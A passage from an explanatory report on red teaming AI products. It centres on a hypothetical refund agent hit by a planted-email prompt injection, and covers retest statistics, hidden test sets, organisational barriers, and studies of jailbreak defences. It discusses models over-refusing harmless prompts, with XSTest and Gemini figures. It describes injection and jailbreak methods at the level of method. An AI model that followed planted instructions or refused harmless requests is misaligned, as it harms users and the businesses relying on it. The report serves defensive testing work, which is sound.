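Reducing a product's permissions limits the damage even from attacks that nobody has discovered. If Parcel can refund at most $25 without an employee's approval, one bad refund costs at most $25. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires a login, and to read its confirmation requests carefully. The drawback is that these limits reduce the product's autonomy, which was the reason for building it.

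Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise developers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text can produce any output. If that is right, system design and permissions should be the main protection wherever money or private data is at stake. Training and filters then reduce how often bad outputs reach that protection. Parcel could get a filter this week and the order check next month, and keep both. The Microsoft team also warns that fixes can create new risks. For example, a filter that saves every blocked email creates a new store of customers' addresses.

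### Attacking the repaired product

Parcel's filter will probably stop the original email, because its developers used that email to build it. The testers therefore need variants that exploit the same weakness, which can differ in wording, language, where the instructions appear or what they request. *CART* (2026), a framework for automated red teaming, uses stored attacks to create new ones that suit the product under test. During a run, it uses the results of each attempt to plan the next.

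If a variant works, the developers repair the product and the testers attack it again. Microsoft used this kind of cycle on Phi-3, a family of small language models that it began releasing in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes five stages. The developers assembled training examples, trained the model on them and ran safety benchmarks to choose a version for testing. The AI Red Team then attacked that version. The developers used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, then began the cycle again with new training examples.

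The testers imitated an ordinary user who asks directly for harmful content and a somewhat more skilled one who uses well-known jailbreaks. They tried single prompts and longer conversations. PyRIT automated much of the work, and the testers checked its scores by hand.

After several rounds, Microsoft's models produced 75 percent less harmful content on average, in response to a set of the red team's prompts, than models with no safety training. This comparison can't show how much the later rounds added to the first. The red team's findings had also shaped the training, so the reduction might have been smaller on attacks the team had never used. When the team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer model, role-playing over several turns still produced violent content and fake news in all four languages tested.

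For Phi-3, people devised the attack strategies and software helped run them. OpenAI has since automated the search for attacks and built it into training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to small collections of attacks, learning to resist the patterns in them while staying vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red can typically change one thing that a defender reads, such as a search result, and can test drafts before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward when the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

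OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, had succeeded at least 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), succeeds less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios from a red teaming competition, compared with 13 percent for human testers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss, and OpenAI continues to use human and outside testers.

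### Harmless requests that a fix blocks

A model that refuses every request would pass every safety retest. The Phi-3 developers therefore also used XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts that most models should refuse and 250 harmless ones they should answer. The table gives results for four Microsoft models and one from Meta.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
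| Phi-2 (an earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but also 66 of the 250 harmless ones. Microsoft describes this as a well-known trade-off, but its size varies a great deal between models. Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many of the harmless ones.

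Google had a similar problem with its Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests. On Google's automated tests in English, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7 percent fewer policy violations than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its score for helpfulness and following instructions was 13.2 percent lower. Google then trained the next generation to refuse less. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6 percent higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on helpfulness and still had 8.2 percent fewer violations. People reviewed the replies that lost safety points and found that the overwhelming majority had been scored incorrectly or were minor violations.

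Even a small rate of wrongful blocking can affect many people. If Parcel's filter stops 0.5 percent of 4,000 genuine emails a day, it blocks about 600 a month. That may be too many if the retailer receives only five attacks a month and each would cost it $25. The retest should include harmless emails that resemble the attack, such as one from a customer who writes "please ignore my last message". Testers should run these before and after the fix and count how many Parcel handles properly. OpenAI ran separate tests for over-refusal on GPT-5.6 and reports that the model became more robust without losing normal capabilities.

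### How many clean retests are enough

Suppose the planted email triggered a refund in 12 of 60 attempts (20 percent) before the fix and in 0 of 30 afterwards. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the rate were still 20 percent, the chance of 30 failed attempts would be 0.8<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.1 percent. But the original 20 percent is an estimate. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both sets of results, gives a probability of about 0.5 percent for a drop this large if the fix had no effect. By either calculation, the fix clearly lowered the attack's success rate.

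A fix may not have done enough even if every retest is clean. At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with *n* clean attempts is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 9.5 percent for 30 attempts. Ruling out a failure rate *p* takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) clean attempts, rounded up, which is 299 for a rate of 1 percent.

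At a remaining rate of 2 percent, someone with 50 independent tries has a 64 percent chance of at least one success, by the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The table combines the two calculations, using the highest rate that each clean retest does not rule out.

| Clean attempts | Highest remaining rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
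|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

These formulas assume that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, which is often untrue in practice. If the 30 attempts consist of three emails sent ten times each, and the filter always treats the same email in the same way, the testers have effectively run only three tests. The highest remaining rate among emails of that kind is then 63 percent. *PACE* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, groups attacks that share a task and calculates the uncertainty from whole groups.

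Real attackers also learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model broke more defences when it could see each result before trying again than when its tries were independent. The 64 percent may therefore be too low for a patient attacker, although it would be too high if Parcel blocked a sender after a few suspicious emails. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, counts an entire adaptive attack as one trial, however many steps it takes. For Parcel, 30 such trials would mean 30 separate attackers, each starting afresh.

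The comparison is fair only if the emails, settings and scorer are the same before and after the fix. The testers should also count technical failures separately, as *PACE* does. If Parcel times out on six of the 30 attempts, only 24 are clean, and the highest remaining rate rises to 11.7 percent. The team should also decide on the number of attempts in advance. If the true rate is 5 percent, a batch of 30 comes out clean 21 percent of the time. A team that runs up to three batches and reports the best one will have a clean result 52 percent of the time.

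### Running the tests before each release

Once Parcel passes, the original email and some of its variants join the tests the company runs before each release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every new deployment pass the full set. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that a better overall score can hide a decline on one type of weakness, so the team should look at each type separately.

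The routine run can use 14 attempts per test instead of 299, which cuts the total for 200 stored tests from 59,800 attempts to 2,800. If somebody removes the filter and the attack works 20 percent of the time again, 14 attempts have a 96 percent chance of catching it. The team can save the longer runs for new fixes and for failures that could cause serious harm. A short run will usually miss a failure whose rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 percent.

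False alarms matter more as the set grows. If each of 200 tests has an independent 1 percent chance of failing because of a scoring mistake, a perfectly safe release has an 87 percent chance of at least one alarm. Developers who get one almost every time will soon ignore them. Somebody should read the output behind each alarm before it blocks a release, and repair any test that keeps raising false ones. Rerunning a failed test until it passes would hide real failures that happen only occasionally.

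### Hidden variants and old tests

A drawback of sharing working prompts widely is that a stored test becomes less informative when developers work directly on passing it. If Parcel's developers have all 40 stored emails, they can adjust the filter until it blocks those 40, whether or not it would block a new one. A model's trainers can do the same by using the emails as training examples. The company then sees a nearly perfect score but may be no safer.

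The remedy is to hide some variants from everyone who builds or trains the product. *GIM* (2026), a general benchmark of AI reasoning, keeps 205 of its 820 problems private. A model that has trained on the public problems should score higher on them than on the private ones. The retailer could hide ten of its 40 emails, chosen at random. If Parcel then resists 99 percent of attempts with the shared emails but only 80 percent with the hidden ones, its developers have probably fitted the fix to the examples they had.

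Hidden tests are more demanding if they differ in kind from the shared ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back entire sets of tasks, including everything on agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks in these hidden tests, but 99.95 percent of GPT-Red's attempts to override its instructions directly in the conversation. These are different kinds of attack, so overfitting can't explain the whole gap, but someone who saw only the second figure would think the model resists almost every attack.

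Google's approach to hidden tests would also suit the retailer. At Google, people outside the model's development team run the assurance tests, which inform release decisions. They share general findings with the developers but not the prompts. The retailer's red team could likewise tell Parcel's developers that instructions in attachments still get through, without sharing the emails that showed this. If the developers need one of those emails to fix the problem, the red team can move it to the shared set and write a new hidden one.

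Test sets also need replacing as attacks and products change. Google updates its own for this reason and accepts that strict comparisons between model generations become difficult. The retailer can reduce this problem by running the old and new sets together for one release, so that nobody mistakes a harder test for a less safe product. OpenAI notes that its latest models already score close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. Such tests can't measure further progress, but they are still worth running briefly in case scores fall. The team can retire a test if its attack has become impossible, if company policy now allows the output, or if a broader test has caught the same failure with the fix deliberately switched off.

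## Why findings fail to reach other teams, and how to measure it

A repository and a set of regression tests help only if people record what they find and other teams look it up. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held between February and May 2025 with 19 people who build products on language models, at organisations from tiny start-ups to very large companies. Seventeen collected user feedback, but only six described documenting and sharing their evaluation work, for example as a library of prompts. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

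Many of these teams also couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap", because a team that has the results still doesn't know what to change. The gap also makes findings hard to pass on. If Parcel's developers don't know why Parcel misquoted the refund policy, Ledger's developers can't tell whether Ledger is likely to make the same kind of mistake. The interviews were mostly about product quality, though, and red teamers face extra obstacles.

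### Seventeen interviews in China

The closest study of those obstacles is *Organization Matters*, by Ren, Cheon and Li (2025). They interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do: five internal testers at technology companies, three engineers who also did red teaming, two people from outside testing firms, five university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on crisis management. They recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. The first two interviews were trials. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average and covered daily work, tools, relations with colleagues and stress.

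The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Only two were women. People also tend to recruit acquaintances whose experiences are similar to their own. The study includes a lot of what testers said about their managers, but very little from managers themselves. It can therefore show how findings get lost inside a company, but not how often.

**Resistance.** Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding may mean expensive rework and a missed launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to save trouble later. Another tester's team broke into an AI weather prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers had earlier liked the team's fabricated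 disaster reports and thought the reports might work as social media promotion. When the managers understood what the attack meant, they angrily ordered the testers to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defending team could not repair it.

The testers in these disputes were often junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues did not trace what happened to individual findings, but an intern whose boss wants the defenders to win has good reason to write a mild report or none at all. Better search tools won't help other teams find a failure that nobody recorded.

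Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes take less work and testers seem less disruptive. The retailer's testers could question Parcel's power to issue refunds while it is still only proposed in a design document. Testers should also be able to file a finding in the repository before the product's managers have seen it. Managers can comment on the entry or dispute its severity, but they shouldn't be able to remove it.

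**Minimum compliance.** Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" for companies that fix only the worst problems, or only those a regulator would punish. An outside expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people each monitored their own set of keywords and discussed nothing beyond those sets. An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

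The records from this kind of testing are of little use to anyone else. For example, a list of banned words that a chatbot repeated doesn't describe a weakness another team could look for. Not every company in the study worked this way. One that was testing an AI therapy product arranged for a counsellor to follow up when test users seemed distressed, because it felt responsible for people helping with the test.

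A red team may also find few problems because the way it works steers it away from them. A university researcher said that testers who know how a model was trained look for flaws related to that training, become less creative and fall into the defenders' traps. The outside expert said his manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid strategies already documented online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed those.

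The manager's assumption would be especially harmful in a company with a shared repository, because a fix in Parcel may do nothing for Ledger. If managers treat each new entry as a solved problem, sharing a finding makes other teams less likely to test for it, and repeated failures may increase.

Each operation should therefore begin with the known weaknesses that could apply to the product. In a ten-day test of Ledger, the testers might spend the first two days on these and the other eight on new attacks. They should also record the tests that the product passes, so the next team knows someone ran them.

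### Whether shared findings make testers less inventive

The university researcher's remark points to a reasonable objection to pooling findings. Testers who have just read forty lessons about planted emails may spend the whole week trying only that attack. The researchers who urged companies to share their red teaming methods in 2020 had a similar worry. But the remark is one person's opinion about testers who knew a product's defences, and knowing how other products failed may have a different effect.

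*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from a large simulation. A language model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, each naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. An AI attacker then followed each version against five models, using the same attack method every time. The study has usable results for 20,812 attempts.

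Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4 percent of the time when they didn't. But naming a narrower target lowered the success rate for two of the three kinds of harm. From the broadest wording to the narrowest, the rate fell from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for harm to people's autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell at the middle level and then rose to 22.7 percent, slightly above the rate with the broadest wording. Past findings might therefore help testers as examples of how an attack works, but hinder them if a manager turns those findings into a narrow list of things to look for.

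That reading needs some caution. Only some of the five original instructions included examples, and the researchers did not add or remove them at random, so another difference between the instructions could explain the gap. The testers were also language models, and people may react differently. Most importantly for this objection, a success rate does not measure inventiveness. An attacker that exploits one weakness a hundred times gets the same score as one that finds a hundred different weaknesses.

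Companies can act before settling the question by having some testers work without seeing the repository. For Ledger, two testers could start from the stored findings while two others receive only a product description and a list of harms to prevent. The second pair should also avoid Ledger's developers, so that they don't learn which defences to expect. After a week, the pairs compare notes, and all four testers can read everything.

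The second pair will waste some time rediscovering known failures, although each rediscovery shows that an attacker could find the same thing unaided. The retailer can learn whether reading the repository narrows people's ideas by counting the new weaknesses each pair finds per day over several operations. The pairs should swap roles between operations, because otherwise any difference may only reflect which pair is better at the job.

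Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in people from outside the organisation to counter inertia. Outsiders suit the second role well because they haven't read the repository. A firm with only one tester can get part of the benefit by having that person attack the product freely for a few days before looking anything up.

### Reorganisations and departures

Findings also get lost when the people who know about them move. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Several mentioned frequent reorganisations, and one, an intern, had three bosses in three months and could not get knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating earlier projects. The evidence of repeated work comes from one intern, and AI ethics is a different job from red teaming. But like many red teamers, these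 workers had little formal authority and relied on personal contacts to get anything changed. When a company moves people around, they have to rebuild those contacts.

Large AI developers reorganised several safety teams in 2026. OpenAI merged its safety and research groups in July as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each type of risk all report to its new head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, and some staff worried that the move might weaken the team's ability to spot risks (DIGITIMES, 2026, *Google moves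 AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*).

None of these articles reports a lost finding, but a reorganisation leaves many findings in a repository assigned to people who are no longer responsible for them. After each reorganisation, the person responsible for the retailer's repository should check the owner of every open finding, starting with those that have no fix.

When people leave the company, nobody can ask them what a vague entry meant. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him calling himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". At a company where three and a half years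 is a long tenure, few people will remember why a team dropped a test four years ago.

Distressing work may drive out some of the most experienced testers. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming poses risks that content moderation does not, because testers help create the material. A tester may have to write as a white supremacist would, get the model to join in, document the result and repeat. Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

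Most companies in the Chinese interviews offered testers no formal psychological support. One participant described a team where checking AI-generated pornography affected the male testers' private lives. Some moved to other work and one resigned. Managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. The change kept the work going but didn't make it less harmful, and the men who left took their experience with them.

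Nobody knows how many red teamers leave for this reason. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content, and 46 percent had less than two years' experience in their roles. This doesn't show that red teamers are leaving, because only nine of the 67 did any red teaming and a rapidly growing field would have many newcomers even if nobody left. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) assessed content moderators in clinical interviews and found signs of a raised risk of mental health problems in some of them. It didn't assess them before they took the job, so it can't show that the work caused this. Research on red teamers themselves is even scarcer, as *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out.

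A company can take sensible precautions without a precise figure. It can let testers decline a topic, rotate the worst topics among people who agree to do them, and pay for counselling. At least two people should know each area well, so that one can step back without the company losing that knowledge. Sharing results can also help, because if one team has already produced and judged a set of violent replies, another team may be able to use the verdicts without anyone reading such material again.

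### What to measure

Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that product teams worked towards numerical targets and tended to give lower priority to work without one. Sharing test results will also get lower priority if nobody measures it. Companies can easily count repository entries or searches, but both can rise while the same failures keep recurring.

The most useful measure is the share of applicable product tests in which a known weakness appears. Each test checks one product for one weakness, with a fixed number of attempts and a fixed scorer. A test is applicable if the product has the features that make the weakness possible. For example, the test for "follows instructions in documents from outside" applies to any assistant that reads such documents. A weakness is known if its lesson was in the repository long enough before the test for the product team to act on it, perhaps 30 days.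 If five known weaknesses could affect Ledger and two appear, Ledger adds two failures and five tests to the company's totals.

Somebody outside the product team should decide, before seeing any results, which tests apply. The company also needs a complete list of its AI products and who tests them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends mapping an organisation's red teaming in this way to find gaps in coverage and coordination.

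Two other measures give an earlier warning, because they show whether people are doing the work that should prevent repeats.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to checks elsewhere | Median number of days until someone has tested each product that may share the weakness | Leaving out products that nobody has checked makes the company look fast |
| Share of findings with a regression test | Fixed findings with a working stored test, divided by all fixed findings that a stored test could cover | A test that would pass even without the fix still adds to the total |

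Including unchecked products can change the median a lot. Suppose nine products may share Parcel's weakness. Testers check five of them after 3, 6, 10, 20 and 45 days, and after 60 days they still haven't checked the other four. The median for the five checked products is 10 days. For all nine it is 45 days, because the four unchecked products have already waited longer than any of the checked ones.

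To find regression tests that don't work, the red team can pick a few each quarter, switch off the fixes they check in a test copy of the product, and see whether the tests fail. A company that stores a test for 36 of its 40 suitable findings has nominal coverage of 90 percent. If 25 percent of the sampled tests still pass without the fix, its real coverage is probably closer to 68 percent.

### From 35 to 20 percent

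Suppose the retailer ran 40 applicable tests in the year before it introduced the repository, and at least one known weakness appeared in 14 of them. The following year, this happened in 10 of 50 tests. To compare the years fairly, someone has to work out from the earlier reports which weaknesses the company already knew about at the time. The share of tests with a known weakness fell from 35 to 20 percent, which looks like a great success.

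The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. For two shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, from *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> tests, the usual approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> ± 1.96 × √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub>].

Here the interval is 0.15 ± 0.185, or about −4 to 34 percentage points. The results are compatible with a very large improvement, no change, or a slight deterioration. If the true shares were 35 and 20 percent, the retailer would need about 138 tests in each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

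Even that figure holds only if the tests are independent. Results from the same product tend to be similar, because they partly depend on how careful its developers were. With *m* tests per product and a correlation of *r* between results from the same product, *n* tests carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the 50 tests cover ten products, with five tests each and a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 23 independent ones, and the true interval is wider still.

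Raw counts of repeated failures can rise even when the share of tests that find them is falling. More testing nearly always finds more failures, and a company that starts to take repeated failures seriously will usually test more. If the retailer had run 100 tests in the second year and known weaknesses had appeared in 20 percent of them, the count would have risen from 14 to 20 while the share fell by the same 15 points. A manager who saw only the counts might close the repository when it was starting to help.

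A repository also makes repeats easier to recognise. Before it existed, Ledger's testers would have recorded a planted invoice as a new discovery because they had never heard of Parcel's planted email. Once they can look up the email, they record the invoice as a repeat. They may also search harder for weaknesses they have read about. The retailer can limit these effects by having the same people classify both years' findings by the same rules, and by giving testers the same tests and instructions each year. In Feffer and colleagues' simulation, the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the choice of model did.

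### Introducing the repository in stages

Comparing two years has another weakness that more tests can't fix, which is that other things also change in a year. If the retailer's supplier released a model that was better at ignoring planted instructions, repeated failures would have fallen even if teams had shared nothing.

The retailer can separate the two effects by giving teams access at different times. Suppose it randomly divides its 12 product teams into three groups of four. The first group gets access in April, the second in July and the third in October. Each quarter, the central red team runs the same kinds of tests on every product, with 40 tests per group. The figures below are invented and much tidier than real ones would be.

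| Quarter | Access from April | Access from July | Access from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| April to June | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| July to September | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Between the first two quarters, the share of tests with a known weakness fell by 15 percentage points in the group that got access and by 5 points in the two groups that didn't, perhaps because of the new model. The best estimate of the benefit from sharing is therefore 10 points. When the second group got access in July, its share fell by 10 points while the third group's stayed the same, which makes coincidence less likely. By October every team had access, so no comparison group remained.

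Random order matters because the keenest teams would otherwise volunteer to go first, and they might have improved anyway. The analysis should also treat the team, not the single test, as the unit that received access. With only 12 teams the estimate will be rough, but other causes will be less likely to account for it than for a before-and-after difference.

Urgent warnings must still go to every team at once, including those that are waiting. Only the searchable records, the full lessons and help with using them should arrive in stages. Developers in different groups will talk to each other, and a repair to a shared component helps all the groups. The warnings, conversations and shared repairs make the groups more alike, so the measured benefit will probably be smaller than the real one.

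A firm with three products can't run such a comparison, but it can investigate every repeated failure. It should establish whether anyone recorded the original finding, whether the second team looked for it and found it, and whether they had time to act on it. If the team never searched, better labels won't help. If its developers read the lesson in March and launched in April without a fix, a better repository would not have prevented the failure, because the problem was the decision to launch.

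## Evidence from AI systems on whether known failures recur

If the retailer introduced sharing in stages, it would learn what sharing does in its own company. For a more general answer, researchers would have to compare teams that can read each other's findings with similar teams that can't, and none of the studies below does this. They show whether a fix built from a few known attacks also stops new ones, whether failures return when a developer updates a model, and whether several companies have the same weakness at once. These results are still relevant to sharing, because if a fix stopped only the exact attack it was built for, a finding from Parcel would be of little use to Ledger.

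### Variants of known attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a defence can learn from a single example of a successful attack. Because no existing defence stopped every jailbreak, they proposed that companies watch for new ones and block each kind quickly.

The experiment used six known jailbreak strategies, each in two forms. The defences could learn from the familiar form but not from the other, a variant that changed part of the strategy. Each set of attacks used 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set, so a defence couldn't do well by memorising the requests. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each sat behind a guard, a separate model that checks a prompt before the main model answers it.

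The researchers then gave the defences a few successful attacks per strategy, starting with one. Another language model wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, keeping the style of the example but changing the harmful request. Five defences used the imitations in different ways.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | The guard trains on attacks and harmless prompts | Best on familiar attacks and on variants |
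| Text patterns | A language model writes rules that match the attacks' wording | Very good on familiar attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Classifier | A simple classifier compares the prompts' embeddings | Much weaker on variants than on familiar attacks |
| Examples for the guard | The guard sees the five most similar stored attacks next to each new prompt | Held up better on variants than the text patterns did |
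| Added instruction | The system adds protective text to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on variants than on familiar attacks |

Retrained on one example of each attack strategy, the guard cut the average attack success rate by 99.6 percent on familiar attacks and by 93.6 percent on variants absent from its training. If both kinds had worked half the time before, familiar attacks would now work about once in 500 tries and variants about once in 31. At those rates, an attacker with 50 independent tries would still have roughly a 10 percent chance of success with a familiar attack and an 80 percent chance with a variant.

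The guard achieved this while blocking very few additional harmless messages. Peng and colleagues suspect the increase was small partly because the guard trained on harmless messages from the same collection they used to measure wrongful blocking.

The number of imitations mattered a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains. This is a reason to store the exact prompts that caused failures as well as the lessons learned, because a team can turn one prompt into a thousand training examples but can't do the same with a half-page summary of what went wrong.

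*Rapid Response* is a better test of a fix than Microsoft's comparison for Phi-3, in which the red team's findings had shaped the training. But it used only one prepared variant per strategy, and nobody kept changing an attack until it beat the new guard. The experiment also assumes that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which many companies can't do reliably. The same researchers collected the attacks and built the defences, so the results show the value of a fix and of a well-kept example but don't show what happens when one team has to learn from another.

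Attacks also change from month to month as people invent new ones and drop old ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. They took many of the jailbreaks from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and used the votes to simulate how common each would have been on a given day.

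A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. The detector had not changed, so a regression test made from the first month's attacks would have given the same result in December as in March, and only new attacks could reveal the problem.

Each week, the detector labelled that week's prompts and retrained on its own labels, with no human help after the first month. When the researchers allowed it to block one harmless prompt in 1,000, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 to 0.3 percent. This worked as well as having people label every earlier prompt.

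A detector that learns from its own labels can keep up with attacks only while they change gradually. If it labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless, it then trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other requests that it should refuse. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, this method missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for the retrained detector, but it caught some new attacks that the detector missed.

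The study measures the value of keeping a fix up to date. It covers only single messages written by people, and it assumes that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it, though real attackers may do both.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and several kinds of attack. Some attacks disguised every request in a fixed way, whatever the model replied. In others, an attacking model wrote new prompts and revised them based on the target's answers. Five models from different companies judged the results, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four agreed.

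The fixed disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent against Fable 5. Each request went through six disguises, and each disguise counts as an attempt, so these rates aren't directly comparable. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the disguises succeeded on at most 1.0 percent of requests, far below the adaptive attack's 8.5 percent.

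Revising prompts after refusals explains only part of the gap. About half of the adaptive attack's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, when it had little feedback to use, so freshly written prompts probably account for much of the gap. Feedback also helps, as Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found with their attacking model.

Stored attacks in their original form are therefore a poor guide to what will happen next. Both models would score nearly perfectly on a test set of old disguises. Franco doesn't trace any particular fix or stored test, so the study doesn't establish which of Anthropic's measures made the disguises fail.

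### Models that improve and then get worse

Old attacks seem to become less effective as newer models replace older ones. Huang and colleagues, who built the JailMeter scorer, ran 11 published jailbreak methods against 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. The attacks generally succeeded less often against newer models, especially compared with older models from the same family.

The researchers prepared 660 attack prompts with the help of two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, then ran the same prompts on all 12 models, as in a large regression test. Developers had plenty of time to train newer models against these published methods, so the results support the idea that attacks stop working once they are well known. They don't show how the newer models would handle attacks designed for them. A low attack success rate also isn't always the result of a fix. Some small models did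 well because they couldn't follow the attackers' complicated instructions.

Franco's results are less reassuring. Some months after the first tests, Franco added Fable 5.1, a minor update to Fable 5, and ran two of the attack methods on it with the same 7,826 requests. One was the adaptive search. The other rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without using the model's reply. The table gives success rates for all three models.

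| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One persuasive rewrite, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

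If the retailer had moved Parcel from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, Parcel's model would have become much harder to jailbreak. Then updating to Fable 5.1 would have left Parcel with a model that was easier to jailbreak than Opus 4.8.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from giving no answer to 44 percent of the attempts. Among the attempts that got an answer, the adaptive search worked nearly as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. The difference in resistance to persuasion remains when only answered attempts are counted, so greater willingness to answer doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 did so much worse against persuasion.

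Franco also changed the attacker between the two rounds, using one open model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1. This makes the success rates hard to compare. A better attacker could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. In one area, child safety, the success rate under the adaptive search fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent with Fable 5.1. Franco treats the direction of the change as reliable and its size as uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the attacker contributed, but Franco has not done this.

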